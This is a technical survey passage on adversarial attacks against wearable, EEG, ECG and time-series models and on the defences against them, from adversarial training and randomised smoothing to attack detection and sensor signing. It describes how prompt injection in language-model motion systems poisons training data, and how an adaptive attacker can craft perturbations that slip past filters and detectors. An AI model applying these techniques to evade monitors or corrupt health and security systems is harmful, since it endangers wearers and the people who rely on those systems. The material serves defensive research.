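Developers increasingly start from a model someone else has trained. Yang AI Lab trained *Inertia-1*, a 2026 motion model, on over 18 million hours of wrist accelerometer data without labels. With little or no further training, developers can adapt it to sensors on the hip, ankle or chest and use it to recognise activities, analyse gait or predict disease. Such a model contains an encoder, which turns a window of sensor data into a list of features. Developers add a small classifier, or head, that turns the features into an answer.

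A shared encoder could pass on its weaknesses, including any backdoor planted during training, to every product built on it. If its weights are public, an attacker also has most of the information needed for a gradient attack. The attacker can compute how each sensor reading affects each feature, and has to guess only how the product's private head uses those features.

A rough guess at the private head's weights may be enough, because FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative. Suppose raising a reading by one unit increases feature A by 0.3 and lowers feature B by 0.1. If the private head gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, the score rises by 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. An attacker who assumes both weights are 1 calculates 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both results are positive, so the attacker still pushes the reading in the right direction.

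*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) tests this kind of attack on EEG models. The attacker has a public encoder and a few labelled recordings, usually 20 per class, but can't see or query the private model. The attack runs the recordings through the encoder and averages the features for each class. It then rescales the features so that those that vary a lot within a class don't dominate, and uses similarity to the averages in place of the private head's scores. Finally, it takes a single FGSM step with ε = 0.1 on data scaled to unit variance.

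Across 36 combinations of general-purpose encoder, task and training method, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) fell by an average of 22.90 points. An attack designed only to disturb the features, without using class information, lowered it by 5.93 points. Products that kept the encoder unchanged and trained only a head lost an average of 31.78 points. Retraining the whole model reduced the shared weakness but didn't remove it, with an average loss of 14.02 points.

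In these tests, the attacker's recordings came from the same dataset as the private model's training data. In a harder test, they came from one person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment. The task was to tell which of four movements a person was imagining, so random guessing would give 25%. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

| Public encoder | Only the head trained | Whole model retrained |
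|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 48.0 → 33.1 | 52.3 → 43.8 |
| Neuro-GPT | 41.2 → 20.9 | 54.9 → 37.5 |
| CBraMod | 45.4 → 13.0 | 53.7 → 47.0 |

These models were not very accurate before the attack, so many of their correct answers were probably close to a decision boundary and easy to change. The main tests also attack each private model through its own encoder. Computing the attack on one encoder and testing it on products built on another would show how much of the damage depends on sharing an encoder.

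Such attacks could plausibly carry over to wearables, since a shared encoder removes some of the differences that limited transfer between separately trained activity models. But nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a motion encoder, so this remains a conjecture. Inertia-1 would be exposed in this way only if attackers could get its weights, and Yang AI Lab's announcement doesn't mention releasing them publicly.

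### Faults are not attacks

Large-scale pretraining doesn't necessarily make a model robust to bad data. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) compared 21 forecasting models on electricity and weather data with simulated faults. Three of the models (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai) were pretrained and used without further training. Their errors grew by factors of 555, 513 and 366, the three largest increases in the study.

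However, the ranking depends on the measure. By median relative increase in error, which limits the influence of extreme cases, iTransformer came last, TimesFM was 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th.

A fault has a physical cause, such as a drifting sensor that corrupts others downstream, and can be far larger than a calculated perturbation. Even a forecaster that repeats the last reading had an average squared error of 129.5 under the simulated faults, compared with 1.24 on clean data. If the data have unit variance, as the small clean errors suggest, the typical error under faults is about 11 standard deviations. Attacks on time series are often limited to changes of about 0.1 standard deviations.

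Zhao and colleagues placed the faults where they would most affect the forecast, but they didn't calculate them from each model's gradients. A model could stay accurate under such faults and still fail under a small calculated perturbation, or the reverse. The study also tested forecasting rather than classification, and none of its six datasets came from a wearable.

### Instructions hidden in the input

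Some newer systems describe motion in words and have a language model name the activity. Others generate synthetic motion data from written descriptions. Both are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts misleading text or instructions into the language model's input. The attacker needs no gradients and no contact with the sensor.

*AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such attacks, which changed the motion signal, its description or the full prompt. The first target was a system that generates synthetic motion data from text and trains a classifier on it, so the attacks also poisoned the training data. Accuracy on three datasets fell from 92% to 53%, 88% to 48% and 85% to 45%. Standard defences for text recovered only about five percentage points.

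Some of these attacks resembled careless writing, so a user could cause some of the same errors by accident. For example, misspelling "sitting" as "siting" made the system generate an unrelated movement.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that cleans the input, checks whether the text fits the motion signal, and has the language model reason along several paths before it answers. The defence detected 85% of attacks on average and reduced their success rate by 30%, adding about 79 milliseconds of delay on a workstation.

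## Defences and what they guarantee

Most published defences for sensor models are supported only by tests against the attacks their designers tried. A few come with a certificate, a proof that no change to the input below a stated size, under one particular measure, can alter the model's answer. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within that limit.

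### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the ordinary training problem. With θ for the network's weights, it looks for

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause on a training window within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it, usually with PGD. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and the two steps alternate.

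Han trained InceptionTime this way on all 128 UCR datasets, using clean series and adversarial examples made with 40 PGD steps. The table compares the result with defensive distillation and with Han's own defence, an ensemble of six networks. Five of these alter their input in different ways, such as adding noise or setting segments to zero. The first five rows give accuracy in percent.

| | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation | Han's ensemble |
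|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.3 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 62.9 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 57.7 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 44.6 | 52.0 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
| Training time (no defence = 1) | 1 | 22 | 3 | 6.5 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by ten points and lowered accuracy on clean data by 1.6 points. PGD still made a third of the adversarially trained network's correct answers wrong.

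The effect of adversarial training on clean-data accuracy varies widely. Sah and Ghasemzadeh's activity recogniser lost 13.2%, while the classifier at CERN became slightly more accurate. One reason for a loss is that the attacker may be allowed to change each reading by more than half the gap between two activities. Suppose a window of sitting and one of standing differ by 0.08 on every reading. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 0.05 can move both windows to the midpoint, where they are identical and no classifier can label both correctly. Training on such pairs forces the network to give up some accuracy.

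Attacking fewer examples can reduce training time. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* computes perturbations only for the 30% of recordings the model is least certain about, although its aim is better diagnosis from scarce data, not security.

### Why other attacks stay open

The inner maximum is taken only over the changes that the trainer allows. If the budget is 0.05 per reading, training never includes a walking window whose footfall arrives one reading late, because that shift can change a reading by far more than 0.05. The network may still classify the shifted window correctly, but the training does not guarantee it. This fits the warping attack's results on the Epilepsy dataset, where training on PGD examples helped only a little.

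Distillation also protects better against some attacks than others, even when they have the same limit on how much they can change each reading. In Han's test, it raised accuracy by 12.5 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack but by only two under PGD. *SecureSense* (2022), which concerns activity recognition without a worn device, found that mixing attacks also weakens defences. Defense-GAN averaged 89.7% accuracy against FGSM alone and 81.3% against a mixture of two attacks. Gait models trained on iCTGAN's artificial impostors may also be less reliable against other attacks, since they were tested only on random inputs.

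A trainer can choose a set of changes that suits time series better. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain*, replace the fixed budget with a penalty:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(x + δ, y; θ) − λ · D(x, x + δ) ].

The distance D comes from the global alignment kernel. Dynamic time warping uses only the cheapest way to align two series, whereas this kernel combines all of them:

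D = −ν · log Σ exp(−d_π / ν),

where d_π is the cost of alignment π and ν sets how much the expensive alignments count. Suppose there are three alignments, with costs of 1, 2 and 4. With ν = 1, D is about 0.65. With ν = 0.1, the cheapest alignment dominates and D is almost exactly 1, the warping distance. Unlike the minimum, the sum changes smoothly with the readings, which suits gradient methods. In a speech test by the kernel's designers, *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, it cut the error rate to 5.4%, from 11.5% with an earlier warping kernel.

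Computing D exactly takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the window's length, and training would repeat the computation at every update. Belkhouja and colleagues therefore sample some alignments at random and keep a running average. They write that they used 15% of all alignments, which can't be literally true, because even two series of 30 readings, the length of their RacketSports data, have more than 10²¹ alignments.

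In their graphs, the method usually keeps accuracy higher than training on FGSM or PGD examples does. It also clearly beats a version of itself that uses an L2 distance on three datasets, including RacketSports, and roughly matches that version on two others. But they tested it only against FGSM, PGD and random noise. None of these shifts or stretches a signal in time, so the results don't show whether training with an alignment distance protects against warping.

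### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a certificate. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading, classifies the noisy window, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that the ordinary classifier gives that label under noise. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 norm below

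r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) credits this result to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal random variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28.

The formula can be derived from the case of a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance d from the window, noise keeps the window on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p gives d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). An attacker who moves the window by d toward the boundary reaches it, and noise is then equally likely to produce either answer. By the theorem, no other shape of boundary with the same p lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

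The defender has to estimate p by sampling. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 noise draws per series and a related formula. Its bound grows with σ, whereas the flawed TSA-STAT certificate shrinks as the noise grows.

With activity windows that start 1.28 seconds apart, 1,000 draws per window would require running the network about 780 times a second, a heavy load for a watch.

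### What the radius covers in a long window

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32. An attacker could change one reading by that much without altering the answer. But if the change is spread evenly over 384 readings, each can move by only 0.32/√384, or about 0.016. Over the 3,000 readings of a CAPTURE-24 window, each can move by only 0.006.

Covering every change of up to 0.1 per reading in a 384-reading window requires a radius of 1.96. With p = 0.9, σ would have to be 1.53, so on data with unit variance the noise would be larger than the signal.

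Some motion data can tolerate that. Dong and colleagues tested smoothing on CricketX, a motion dataset with 12 classes and 300 readings per series. The table gives their results for a single InceptionTime network and also shows the average radius spread evenly over the readings.

| Noise σ | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Change per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 0.230 | 0.013 |
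| 0.4 | 83.1% | 0.814 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 82.3% | 1.463 | 0.084 |
| 1.6 | 78.5% | 2.078 | 0.120 |

A network can average out much of the noise when the class depends on a pattern that runs through many readings. The average radius in the last row therefore reaches 0.1, a common budget in benchmark attacks, but accuracy is about four points lower than with σ = 0.1. Some series have a much smaller radius than the average.

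ChlorineConcentration, a set of sensor readings, was much less suited to smoothing. Raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the average radius from 0.144 to 3.228 but reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 54.8%. A large radius can simply mean that the classifier's output does not depend on its input. A model that gives every series the same label has an unlimited radius, because the certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

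To increase the radius, Dong and colleagues set a random tenth of the readings to zero during training. They then classified each series by averaging the network's outputs over five fixed patterns of missing readings. On ChlorineConcentration with σ = 0.4, this raised the average radius from 0.243 to 0.532. The method took a fifth of the training time of an ensemble of five networks, but it often reduced accuracy on recurrent networks, which handle missing readings badly.

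Shifts in time are harder to certify. Suppose each of three axes records a unit-variance wave that repeats twice a second, sampled 50 times a second. Starting the window one reading (0.02 seconds) later changes it by an L2 distance of about 4.9, about 15 times the certified radius of 0.32, although the movement is the same. The classifier may still get the delayed window right, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

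Other certificates use different distances. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts a method from images that uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of a signal's content moves and how far. The method adds noise to the plan for that movement instead of to the readings. Such a certificate still covers only changes that are small by its own distance.

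### CPR and the difference between a test and a certificate

Jia and Liao argue that ECG networks are fragile because they rely on details unrelated to disease. Their December 2025 defence, CPR (causal physiological representation learning), is designed to make the network use the P wave, QRS complex and T wave instead.

CPR has a content encoder, which produces a code for the diagnostic shapes, and a style encoder, which produces one for the background. A mask marks which readings belong to the P, QRS and T waves. During training, a decoder must rebuild the marked readings from both codes and the rest from the style code alone. Other losses penalise dependence between the two codes and any change in the content code when the trainer swaps in another style code. The last loss penalises changes in the content code under a one-step gradient attack, so CPR includes a light form of adversarial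 training.

The table gives F1 scores on PTB-XL, a public set of 12-lead recordings, with and without the smooth attack of Han, Hu and colleagues.

| Defence | Clean | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense (denoising) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

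CPR recovered more than a third of the loss, but adversarial training did much better. Both need only one run of the network per recording. Jia and Liao treat adversarial training as an upper reference because it trained on the same attack they used in the test. They say it requires a prohibitive amount of computation but report no training times.

The mask may contribute little. In a separate comparison of variants, full CPR scored 0.613 under attack, and a version called "naive" disentanglement scored 0.608. Jia and Liao don't describe that version, but if it lacks the mask, using the heartbeat's shape raised the score by only 0.005. Removing the consistency losses lowered the score to 0.273.

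The paper also states that CPR matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing, but it reports no certified radius for either method. The two methods got the same F1 score, which measures performance against only one attack. Smoothing can come with a proof that covers untried attacks, and an equal score in one test doesn't give CPR such a proof.

CPR has its own proof, but it covers only changes outside the mask, for a simplified linear encoder. A smooth perturbation can also alter the heartbeat itself, which the proof does not cover. The proof also has a gap within those limits. Jia and Liao conclude that because the loss for rebuilding the heartbeat excludes errors in the background, it has no effect on the weights applied to the background. But those weights still affect the code from which the decoder rebuilds the heartbeat. If the voltage just before a P wave helps to predict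 the wave's height, using it can lower the loss, so training can preserve those weights and an attacker can then change the code through the background.

### Detecting an attack and choosing another model

A system can also look for signs of an attack and respond. In *ReLATE+*, Kocal, Gungor and colleagues (2025) combine attack detection with a choice among 14 network designs. They tested the system against seven attacks on six datasets, mostly of human activity.

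The detector learns what clean series look like under two transforms. The Fourier transform describes a whole series by its frequencies, and the wavelet transform also locates brief disturbances in time. The detector measures the share of series that look unusual under each transform and uses the higher share. If that share is below 13%, it treats the dataset as clean, and if it is above 87%, as fully attacked. In between, it examines five segments separately.

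If the system finds an attack, a second classifier classifies the perturbations as resembling either those of FGSM and similar attacks or those of DeepFool, ElasticNet and the Boundary Attack. This classifier was right 88.7% of the time. The system then finds the most similar dataset in its records, trains the three designs that best resisted such attacks there, and keeps the best one.

With a budget of ε = 0.1 for the attacks that have one, the detector recognised 40 of the 42 combinations of dataset and attack as fully attacked. It missed DeepFool, which makes very small changes, on two datasets. It also flagged the clean version of one dataset, BasicMotions, as fully attacked, so its seven successes there are little evidence that it can detect attacks. On the other five datasets, it recognised 33 of the 35 combinations.

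Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. At ε = 0.01, the average detection rate under the four gradient-sign attacks fell from 82–84% to 54–58% for the Fourier transform, and from 90–93% to 43–45% for wavelets.

On clean data, the chosen model averaged 93.45% accuracy, compared with 95.00% for the best of the 14 designs and 81.00% for a random choice. Under full attack, it was fooled only 1.9 percentage points more often than the most robust design. But even the most robust design can be weak, and on one gesture dataset attacks still fooled the chosen model 42.9% of the time.

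Kocal and colleagues report that the system takes about 77% less computing time than trying every design, which makes it useful for choosing a model for a new deployment. It is less useful for protecting a running fall detector, because it needs labelled data to train the three candidates and assesses a batch of series by the share that look unusual. Where it flags 4% of clean series, an attacker could alter one series in 20 and stay below the 13% threshold. Comparing several sensors on the same body, by contrast, can expose a single false window.

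### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose a filter F cleans each window before a classifier f reads it. A test that computes perturbations on f alone shows only how the system handles an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. An attacker who does know can compute the gradient of J(f(F(x)), y) and choose a perturbation that survives filtering, as the smooth ECG attack does with its own smoothing. To evade a detector with an alarm score s, the attacker can maximise

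J(x + δ, y) − λ · s(x + δ),

which rewards perturbations that fool the classifier without raising the alarm. If the filter or detector has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation.

Randomised defences need to be tested against an attacker who averages over the randomness. Suppose the true average derivative for one reading is 0.1, but each random draw adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 100 draws does so 98% of the time.

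Dong and colleagues note that researchers later bypassed defences that rely on hiding gradients. This matters for Han's ensemble, because Han attributes its strength to random changes that stop the attacker's gradient from matching the network's next run. The attacks in Han's test ran for up to 1,000 small steps, which may have averaged out some of the randomness, but Han reports no attack designed to do so.

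Neither Kocal and colleagues nor Jia and Liao report an attack designed to get past their defence. Jia and Liao also don't say whether their smooth attack used gradients computed through CPR. *WearGuard* (2025) cleans signals from wearable motion sensors with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. It recovered over 85% of clean accuracy under four attacks, but the abstract doesn't mention an attacker who knows about the autoencoder.

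Chathoth and Lee's gait experiment shows why such tests matter. Their retrained classifier resisted the original generator, but a new generator trained against it succeeded nearly as often as the original had.

### Signing readings at the sensor

Digital signatures protect the path from the sensor to the model, not the model itself. The sensor stores a secret key and uses it to compute a short code from each block of readings. The server checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one reading. Unlike a certified radius, this protection doesn't depend on the size of the change or the distance metric used to measure it.

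Signing adds little data. At two bytes per reading, a window of 384 readings takes 768 bytes, and a common type of signature adds 64. The sensor should sign the stream before any software cuts it into windows, so that each reading has the same signed value in every window that contains it. The server must then do the filtering and scaling, because those steps change the readings and would invalidate the signature. It must also receive the raw motion data, which reveals more about the wearer than an activity label does.

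| Attack | Would a signature stop it? |
|---|---|
| An app or connection alters the readings | Yes |
| Someone submits random features | Yes, if the server computes the features |
| Someone replays an old recording | Only if the signature covers a time or a fresh code from the server |
| Sound shakes the accelerometer | No |
| A person imitates the owner's walk | No, if they carry the owner's device |
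| A contributor mislabels training data | No |

In the last three cases, the sensor signs exactly what it measured, so defending against sound attacks still requires changes to the hardware or to the timing of the readings.

If the phone's main processor signs the readings, an attacker who controls that processor can alter them before signing. Keeping the signing key inside the sensor chip prevents this, but wearers who want to cheat an insurer own the device and have plenty of time to try to extract the key. They can also fake the movement itself, and the signatures will still be valid.
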